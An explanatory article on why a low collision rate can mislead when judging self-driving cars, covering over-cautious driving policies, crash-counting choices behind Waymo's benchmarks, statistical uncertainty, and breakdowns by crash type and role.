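# Why a low collision rate can mislead when judging cautious self-driving cars

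## What a collision rate measures and what good driving requires

A self-driving car's collision rate is the number of collisions it has divided by the amount of driving it does. Companies, regulators, insurers and researchers use it to judge how safely these cars drive, and a low rate is usually good news. But a car can reach a low rate either by driving well or by hardly driving at all. At the extreme, a car that never leaves its parking space has no collisions but is useless.

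Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, tried to define safe driving mathematically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes a car in the middle of a highway with other cars on every side. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. This situation arises on any highway with more than two lanes, and forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Anyone who wants a useful car therefore has to accept some risk of a collision and decide what kind of driving makes that risk worth taking.

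The aim of driving is to arrive safely, in reasonable time and comfort, within the rules, and without endangering or obstructing anyone else. Driving examiners already mark people on most of that. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the test. Under its *Guide to assessment and marking*, a candidate fails for a single serious fault, even without a collision. "Stopping and waiting when it is safe and reasonable to proceed" is a serious fault. So is choosing a gear that slows the car so suddenly that the traffic behind has to change speed or direction. The government's advice to people who have taken the test, *Car driving test*, lists examples of "undue hesitation": staying put at a junction when it is safe to go, holding up traffic by driving too slowly, or waiting for someone who has clearly given way.

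Britain's Department for Transport wants to hold self-driving cars to a similar standard. Its consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that they should drive as safely as a "careful and competent" human. It details this standard in ten draft principles, none of which is a number of collisions. They include obeying traffic law, controlling the car smoothly, behaving predictably and being considerate around pedestrians and cyclists.

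### Terms, and who uses the numbers

Judging a self-driving car here means judging its driving policy, the rule or trained model that turns what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. Researchers often call it a planner.

On public roads, the collision rate usually means collisions per mile or per million miles. In simulation, the unit is more often the episode, one short drive through a simulated scene. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) defines the rate as the fraction of episodes in which the car has at least one collision with another vehicle. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports both the share of episodes with a collision and the number of collisions per kilometre. These two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose two policies drive 100 episodes each. One covers 100 kilometres and has five collisions, each in a different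 episode. The other drives more slowly, covers 40 kilometres and has three collisions, also in different episodes. The slower policy looks better per episode, at 3% against 5%, but worse per kilometre, at 0.075 collisions against 0.05. A parked car has a rate of zero per episode but no rate per kilometre, because there are no kilometres to divide by.

Whatever the unit, a collision rate is a proxy for good driving. People measure it because good driving is hard to measure directly.

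An at-fault collision is one that a scoring rule, an insurer or a police officer assigns to the car being judged. How much the total changes when only at-fault collisions are counted depends on the setting. In one set of tests in *AETHER* (2026), a simulation testbed, the traffic replayed recorded movements and could not react to the tested car. The tested car was not at fault in 200 collisions with other vehicles in those tests, and 98% of those 200 were rear-end collisions.

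A human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million miles to June 2026, counting crashes regardless of fault. A simulation benchmark is a standard set of simulated driving scenes with a scoring formula, which lets researchers compare driving policies on equal terms.

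Collision rates inform different decisions. Researchers use them to choose between driving policies, and *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), for example, leads its results with the lowest collision rate in its comparison. Insurers use them to price risk, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has collaborated on research into Waymo's crash record (Quartz, 2026). Waymo treats its published crash data as "retrospective validation", a check after the fact. It decides whether a system is ready for the road through a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

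A collision rate helps regulators less than one might expect when they decide whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of *Automated vehicles* for three practical reasons. Small trials do not produce enough data for a statistically sound answer, a fair benchmark is hard to set when safety varies so much between types of road, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise the car.

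### One street, driven three ways

Suppose a van is parked just before a crosswalk on a 30 mph street. The van hides part of the pavement, so a pedestrian who steps out comes into view only 12 metres ahead of an approaching car. Another car is following the first.

The distance the approaching car needs to stop is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* the time it takes to respond and *b* the rate at which it brakes. Say it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

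A car with a reckless policy holds 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and needs about 22 metres to stop. If somebody steps out, it hits them at about 24 mph. A car with a careful policy slows to 18 mph (8 m/s) as it nears the van, so it needs a little over 9 metres and stops in time. A car with an over-cautious policy halts at the crosswalk and stays there for several seconds after its sensors have a clear view of an empty pavement.

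The reckless policy can have a collision only when somebody steps out. If that happens on average once in 10,000 passes, the policy has a 90% chance of no collisions after 1,000 passes and a 37% chance after 10,000. A long enough count will distinguish it from the careful policy, but counting collisions with pedestrians will never distinguish the careful policy from the over-cautious one, since both stay at zero. Their total collision counts differ only if the following driver runs into the stopped car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that braking harder or earlier than surrounding drivers expect may cause such rear-end crashes.

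The careful car's caution is justified because it removes a real risk and takes only a few seconds. DVSA takes a similar view. It tells examiners not to mark people down for slowing on narrow residential streets or busy high streets, and it expects drivers to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Slowing, stopping or waiting is over-cautious when the burden on the passenger or other people outweighs the risk it removes. In this scene, the long wait removes no risk and holds up the driver behind. DVSA considers hesitation unlikely to be dangerous in itself unless it encourages others to put themselves at risk, for example by losing patience and overtaking across the crosswalk.

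On real streets, the risk that a pause removes is seldom so clear-cut, because it depends on what everyone else might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how a single assumption can make a careful policy over-cautious. Their rule for following another car takes the stopping distance above and subtracts the distance the car in front would need to stop. If both cars travel at the same speed, that distance is *v*²/2*B*, where *B* is the hardest braking by the car in front that the follower allows for. (The full version also allows for the follower speeding up before it responds.) At 15 m/s, with *B* at 8 m/s² and the other values as before, the gap is about 12 metres. If *B* is raised without limit, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, so the gap grows to 26 metres and traffic no longer flows normally.

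Hidden spaces raise the same difficulty. A car that assumes a vehicle could emerge at any speed from behind every building can never pull out of a side street. The Mobileye engineers would let the car make reasonable assumptions about others, such as an upper limit on the speed of a vehicle it cannot see. They want regulators to set the braking values. That seems right, since no formula can determine how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk.

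A test at the University of Michigan shows how much a clean collision record can hide. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, put Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, through 14 kinds of simulated encounter. Besides counting collisions, they graded its behaviour on five steps from aggressive to ultra-conservative. It passed six of the 14, with no collisions in any of them:

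| Encounter | Collisions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0% | Over-reacts in 81% of cases |
| A pedestrian uses a crosswalk | 0% | Waits several seconds after the crossing in 71% of cases |
| A vehicle going the same way strays into the lane | 0% | Aggressive in 51% of cases as the vehicles converge |

Although the same software was overly cautious in one situation, it had a collision in 79% of cases when people crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

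### Three ways the rate can mislead

A collision rate pools unlike crashes, it omits harms that are not crashes, and its meaning changes once somebody optimises it.

Crashes differ in force. Safety researchers measure this by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed caused by an impact, which is a strong predictor of injury. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports to the American road safety regulator had a delta-v below 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch. Each of these adds as much to a simple count of collisions as a crash that puts someone in hospital. Crashes also differ in cause. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure, not from its driving software.

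The safety engineer Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to counting only at-fault crashes as a fix, because someone who dies in a crash is dead whoever was to blame. Koopman would ask instead whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash. If another driver runs a red light and the self-driving car has time to stop but doesn't, the other driver is at fault, though the self-driving car has also driven badly.

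A collision rate leaves out other harms. Koopman's examples include driving past stopped school buses and driving against traffic, which are safety failures even when nobody gets hurt. Koopman also gives an example of harm caused by caution, in which a robotaxi stops in a driving lane to reduce its own risk and blocks an emergency vehicle. Goswami (2026), in *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment*, similarly criticizes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The study found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, a result Goswami calls hard to argue with, but it looked only at crashes.

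Driving more slowly generally reduces collisions without requiring better judgement of the road. *OnCue* (2026), which presents a method for generating dangerous driving scenes, found that policies trained on its scenes collided less than policies trained only on recorded driving. Slower driving might have explained the improvement, so the paper reports three checks on 484 tests, one of which slowed the comparison policy down to see how it performed. A headline collision rate comes with no such check. If a company rewards its engineers for a lower rate, or a training algorithm rewards the policy for one, timid driving is among the easiest ways to achieve it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once people or algorithms optimise it.

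### Why people still rely on it

Crashes are the harm that matters most because they kill and injure people, which a needless pause at a crosswalk very rarely does. They can also be counted, since American rules require companies to report even minor crashes of their automated vehicles. There is no comparable record of the time passengers waste in needless stops.

It is also reasonable to give up some progress for safety. The policy in *CorrectionPlanner* sometimes loses speed briefly when it corrects itself to avoid a collision, and the paper accepts this on the ground that safety should come before marginal gains in efficiency. That is right as long as the losses stay marginal and the collisions avoided are real.

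When a car crashes far more often than human drivers do, its collision rate alone is enough to show that it drives badly. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Comfort and courtesy could not make up for that record. Even Koopman treats a crash record no worse than that of human drivers as a minimum requirement. He adds others, such as obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk onto pedestrians, and holds that a very good score on one requirement cannot make up for failing another.

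## Counting crashes and miles, and choosing a fair comparison

Comparing a fleet with human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles for each. Waymo publishes these figures on its safety hub, a web page it updates as new crash reports come out. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas is 3.77 per million miles. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 1,023. Each of these numbers depends on choices, some of which change the result considerably.

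### Which contacts count as crashes

Most records of human crashes come from the police, who hear about only some of them. Somebody has to report the crash, and the damage usually has to pass a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and $300 in Arizona. Companies with automated vehicles report crashes under the Standing General Order, issued by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Until June 2025 the order had no damage threshold, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

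Early studies of automated cars in California compared mismatched crash rates. Goodall (2021) collects their results in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*. In 2017, Favarò and colleagues compared 23.8 crashes per million miles for automated vehicles with 2.0 for human drivers. The automated figure included contacts that did no damage, while the human figure came from crashes reported to the police. In 2016, Dixit and colleagues compared 21.2 with 0.5. Their human figure came from the California Highway Patrol, whose records covered only state, US and interstate roads, but companies did much of their testing on local streets.

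Also in 2016, Blanco and colleagues counted minor crashes for both self-driving and human-driven cars, and this time the self-driving cars had the lower rate. Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, had 8.8 crashes per million miles, compared with 20.2 for volunteers whose own cars were fitted with cameras and sensors. The Google rate was based on only 11 crashes and could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.6 to 22.8, so it was weak evidence that the cars were safer. But the comparison did show how much of the twelvefold gap could come from differences in which crashes were counted.

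Favarò's comparison had a second flaw, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) found in several studies in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower number makes human drivers look much safer than they are. Scanlon and his colleagues work for Waymo, which benefits from the correction, but the arithmetic is right.

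Waymo avoids the difference in thresholds by focusing on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Even so, NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the recorded rate must be divided by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Scanlon and colleagues found that this correction raises the human rate in San Francisco from 3.98 to 5.82 per million miles. Without it, the hub's overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

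The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. A San Francisco project that checked hospital records found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists severely injured in crashes. The hub also compares crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, using uncorrected police counts as the benchmark. These crashes are 82% less frequent for Waymo than for the benchmark. The correction affects the size of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but Waymo would still have an advantage without it.

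Correcting for unreported minor crashes is close to guesswork. Scanlon and colleagues put the 2022 police-reported rate on American surface streets at 4.1 crashed vehicles per million miles. Adding unreported crashes raises it to 8.9 with NHTSA's estimate, which relies partly on a telephone survey, or to 19.8 with an estimate from cars fitted with cameras. A separate study, mostly of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, found a rate of 64.9 but did not make clear the smallest contact it counted. A company free to choose among these figures could make almost any fleet look good, and Scanlon and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing more serious crashes instead.

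Towing is a poor measure of how serious a robotaxi crash was, because operators tow any car that can no longer drive itself, however slight the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records do not list untouched vehicles, so counting these crashes only for Waymo would inflate its rate. For the same reason, it leaves out crashes in which somebody hits a Waymo parked in a valid space.

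The rule about contact makes the two counts match, but it leaves out crashes that a car causes without being in a collision itself. Suppose a Waymo brakes sharply and the motorcyclist behind falls while trying to avoid it, or a following driver swerves and hits a car in the next lane. Neither crash enters Waymo's rate, even if the company has to report it to NHTSA because the car allegedly contributed. Waymo's claim that its analysis covers the danger of cars stopping unexpectedly in the road is therefore true only when someone runs into the stopped car. The human count also omits crashes that drivers cause without contact, so the comparison is biased only if one group causes more of them per mile than the other. Police records cannot show how often humans cause such crashes.

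### Which miles count

Waymo leaves out miles driven with a human at the wheel, because that person could step in and prevent a crash. It includes miles its cars drive empty, on the way to a passenger or a depot. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Jang examined driverless crashes from several companies. Among the more serious ones, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars to the empty ones.

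Waymo answers that its injury count includes everyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag comparison supports the company, since it shows about the same reduction as the injury comparison.

The type of road also matters. Waymo compares its record with human driving on surface streets and leaves out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Scanlon and colleagues found that the police-reported crash rate for passenger vehicles in San Francisco was 33% higher on surface streets than on all roads combined. A benchmark that included freeways would have made human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where robotaxis mostly drive. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, have since built separate freeway benchmarks for future comparisons.

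Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own miles driven there. *Dynamic Benchmarks* describes this method. During early testing in San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove in areas with fewer human crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into denser areas, and the weighted human rate rose to more than 30% above that average, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. An unweighted benchmark would have made the cars look better against human drivers than it should have at first, and worse later. The hub cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

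The choice of cities moves the headline as well. These are the hub's injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

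San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. A national benchmark, by contrast, would understate Waymo's advantage in the city. Compared with the corrected 2022 national rate of 1.76, Waymo's San Francisco crash rate would look only 62% lower.

Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for companies other than Waymo. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. People outside Zoox, for example, can count the crashes it reports but cannot tell whether that number is high for the distance its cars have driven.

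### Which human drivers

Waymo's benchmark covers everyone who drives in its cities, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for estimating how replacing average driving with Waymo's would affect injuries, but it is too easy a standard for judging whether the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road when it tests how its software avoids collisions. Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

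One partial check is to compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles, by Swiss Re and Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. The gap was only slightly smaller with the newer cars, but we can learn little from this about how Waymo compares with more careful drivers.

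### The IIHS count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, accounts for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the automated side instead of adding missing ones to the human side. The researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road or involved a human driving, along with two that had no usable description. That left 736 crashes across all companies.

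For each one they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, which can make a light bump expensive. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the 736. Only Waymo's crashes could be turned into a rate, and 64 of the reportable ones happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The study's own figures show how much depends on the judgement about reporting:

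| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row, the more cautious of the two that make sense. The top row repeats the mistake of the early California studies. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to a comparable set of crashes and classed 27% of them as reportable or maybe reportable, instead of 22%. If that difference applied evenly to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would be about 61%, so the finding holds under a somewhat stricter test.

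The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. San Francisco therefore shows Waymo's smallest clear advantage in this study but its largest on Waymo's hub. This is partly because the two comparisons cover different crashes, but probably more because they use different human benchmarks. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, and found a human rate of 2.40. Scanlon and colleagues used only San Francisco County and only passenger vehicles, and found 5.86 for 2022. With that benchmark, the rate IIHS calculated for Waymo, 1.56, would be 73% lower than the human rate instead of 35%.

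The California records are also incomplete, because some police agencies send the state only some of their reports on crashes without injuries, or none. If that happened in these areas, both human rates are too low and both comparisons understate Waymo's advantage. IIHS also noticed that the mileage figures for San Francisco and Phoenix changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, but its checks suggested that this did not alter the conclusions.

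Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. The plausible range is 63% to 98% lower, so the difference is clear even with so few crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers. That range runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the data do not rule out that Waymo's cars are struck from behind as often as human-driven cars.

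IIHS and Waymo report nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, but very different crash rates. IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, an 81% reduction. Waymo's hub reports 0.67 and 3.77, an 82% reduction. The two analyses cover different periods and handle unreported crashes in opposite ways, so their agreement is good evidence that the advantage is real. However, they are not wholly independent, because both rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and researchers from both organisations helped write the guidelines for such studies, the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025).

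### How wide the uncertainty is

Even a perfectly matched comparison is subject to luck. If a fleet should expect *λ* crashes over some distance, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, puts the chance of exactly *k* crashes at

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

IIHS's figure for Austin shows how this works with a small count. Waymo had two reportable crashes there in 0.555 million miles, or 3.6 per million. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of *λ* that would not make two crashes a surprisingly low or high result. The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

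$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right) = 0.025, \quad \text{so } \lambda \approx 7.22$$

The lower limit is the value at which two or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) = 0.025, \quad \text{so } \lambda \approx 0.242$$

Dividing both limits by 0.555 million miles gives a range of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The human rate in Austin was 3.48. Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of that to nearly four times as high, so the "3% higher" figure is weak evidence that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers.

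Larger counts narrow the range quickly. For the hub's roughly 182 injury crashes, the same method gives about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below the benchmark of 3.77. This range accounts for chance but not for error in the benchmark. Removing the correction for unreported crashes alone lowers the benchmark by more than one crash per million miles. At this mileage, the choice of comparison matters more than chance, at least for injuries.

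Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. In the simplest version of their calculation the fleet has no fatalities at all. If its true rate were *r* deaths per mile, the chance of none in *M* miles would be *e*<sup>−*rM*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, that chance has to be 5% or less, so

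$$M = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The United States had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, which makes *M* about 250 million miles. A single death would raise it to about 395 million. These figures use a national death rate for all roads, so they illustrate the scale and are not a target for Waymo.

A fleet that does have some fatal crashes, but fewer than human drivers, needs longer still. In their benchmark paper, Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many million miles it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

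| Outcome | 90% below human rate | 50% below | 25% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.5 | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| Serious injury or death | 56 | 240 | 1,065 |
| Death | 340 | 1,451 | 6,429 |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are enough to detect a halving of serious injuries, but not to reliably detect even a 90% fall in deaths. Waymo therefore reports deaths only as part of a category called "serious injury or worse", where its rate is 95% below the benchmark. Its researchers have meanwhile prepared local benchmarks for fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*).

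The drawback of waiting for more miles is that the software changes in the meantime. The hub pools every rider-only mile since the service began, across many versions of the driving policy. If the newest version were worse than the last, the change would take a long time to show in the total, and longest for the rarest and most serious crashes.

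## Splitting the total by crash type, role and severity

An 82% fall in injury crashes does not mean that every kind of crash fell by 82%. A fleet could nearly eliminate one kind and have more of another, and the total would reveal only the balance. Waymo breaks its injury crashes down by type on the safety hub. The figures for human drivers are the crashes they would have had over the same 271.3 million miles:

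| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral, such as sideswipes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
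| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

The rows add up to 989 and 167, less than the overall totals of about 1,023 and 182. The missing crashes are presumably head-on and backing crashes, which Waymo treats as separate types but have no row here.

Front-to-rear crashes, where one vehicle runs into the back of another, make up 17% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had (169 of 1,023) but 48% of Waymo's (88 of 182). Excluding them, Waymo had 94 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 854, or 89% fewer. The overall reduction therefore combines a very large reduction in most crashes with a much smaller one in front-to-rear crashes.

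A total can hide a much worse result than that. Even if Waymo had had twice as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers, its overall rate would still have been 58% below theirs.

Waymo's researchers found the same pattern with about a fifth of the mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with a plausible range of 87% to 99%. There were also statistically significant reductions in injuries in single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes, and crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was not statistically significant in this paper, but it now is in the hub's larger count. No type showed a statistically significant increase,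 but with few crashes of each type, the study could have missed a moderate one.

The intersection result is strong evidence that a careful fleet can be much safer than human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and in most crashes between two vehicles one driver is mainly to blame. A car that never caused an intersection crash, but was no better than human drivers at avoiding crashes caused by others, would cut its involvement by only about half. Waymo's cars cut it by 96%, so they must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused.

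### Who ran into whom

By the same reasoning, the 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes is about what we would expect if Waymo's cars almost never hit the vehicle in front, while other drivers still rear-ended Waymo's cars at the usual rate.

A front-to-rear crash between two vehicles has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. If the human benchmark of 169 crashes splits evenly, human drivers would have had about 84.5 in each role. Waymo vehicles were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, so they were struck from behind in at most 88. Waymo's struck-from-behind rate is therefore at most about 4% above the human rate. This limit assumes the even split, which is only approximate because a vehicle in the middle of a pile-up plays both roles.

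Jang provides a way to refine the estimate. Among American rear-end crashes with at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, human-driven vehicles were the striking and the struck vehicle equally often, which supports the even split. Among driverless cars, nearly all of them Waymo's, there were 0.114 striking vehicles for every struck one. If the same ratio holds for the hub's 88 crashes, someone hit the Waymo in about 79 of them and the Waymo hit someone in about 9:

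| Role in front-to-rear injury crashes | Human drivers | Waymo, estimated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking vehicle | 84.5 | 9 | −89% |
| Struck vehicle | 84.5 | 79 | −7% |

The estimate for striking vehicles is close to the 91% reduction that IIHS found. For struck vehicles, IIHS found a larger but less certain reduction of 40%. The two analyses also cover different crashes, since IIHS included those without injuries.

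Chance alone could move a count of 88 to between about 71 and 108. The correction for unreported crashes matters even more. Without it, human drivers would have had about 57 injury crashes as the struck vehicle, and Waymo's 79 would be 37% above that.

Airbag crashes offer a check because Waymo applies no such correction to them. Human drivers would have had 57 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and Waymo had 34. The same two steps put Waymo's struck-from-behind rate about 7% above the human rate. Some human airbag crashes also go unreported, so the true comparison is probably a little better for Waymo. This evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are hit from behind about as often as human-driven ones, at least in crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag.

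Jang's ratio of striking to struck vehicles should not serve as a safety score on its own. The method, quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times others hit a car as a proxy for how much it drives. If abrupt braking doubled the number of times other drivers ran into a car, its ratio would halve, and it would look better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. Jang acknowledges this problem but sees no sign of it, since driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. This is some reassurance about needless stops but little about abrupt braking, because a car that is still slowing when someone hits it counts as moving.

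The pattern is different in other kinds of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. These figures don't distinguish between a car that stopped to let someone pass and one that stopped in the way.

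Crash descriptions give a little more detail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Of those 48, the Waymo was moving in 13 and standing at a stop sign or traffic light in 24. Any driver might have been standing there, and a following driver should expect to stop there, but the Waymo's position doesn't show how abruptly it had stopped.

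### The early test fleets

The record of earlier self-driving cars looked much worse. Goodall reviewed 256 crash reports that companies testing in California filed between October 2014 and March 2020. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles (plausible range 14.2 to 20.7). Goodall compared this with the rate for the same volunteers in camera-equipped cars that Blanco and colleagues had used. After weighting to match the ages of American drivers, the volunteers were hit from behind 3.6 times per million miles (3.0 to 4.3).

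In 18 of the crashes, a test driver had taken over from the software just before the impact. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 14.5, which is still four times the rate for human drivers.

Much of the gap came from where the cars drove. City traffic gives drivers more chances to run into the car ahead, and the volunteers' rate rose to 6.6 in urban areas and 7.6 in business and industrial ones. Waymo, which tested mainly along the commercial streets of suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4. This is just above the human range for business areas, which ends at 9.4, although Goodall describes it as within that range. Waymo's range overlaps the human one, so the difference could be chance. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. The volunteers did too little city driving to show how much of Cruise's rate was due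 to the streets.

Goodall then separated cars that were moving from those that had stopped. These are struck-from-behind crashes per million miles:

| | Test cars | Volunteers, all roads | Volunteers, business areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Moving | 8.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

(The last column adds up to slightly more than 7.6, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.) Compared with human driving in business areas, the test cars' rate was about five times as high when stopped but only 1.3 times as high when moving. Goodall concludes that if the cars' behaviour contributed, when and where they stopped is a more likely cause than how sharply they braked. The cars made full stops at stop signs and before turning right on red, which following drivers may not have expected. Goodall could not test this explanation because the volunteers' data had no comparable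 figures for these manoeuvres.

A car that spends more time standing still gives other drivers more opportunity to hit it for each mile it covers. The test cars' per-mile rate of being hit while stopped could therefore be high because they stopped in surprising places or because they stood still for longer. Either way, the cause would lie partly in how the cars drove, or in how often the streets made them stop.

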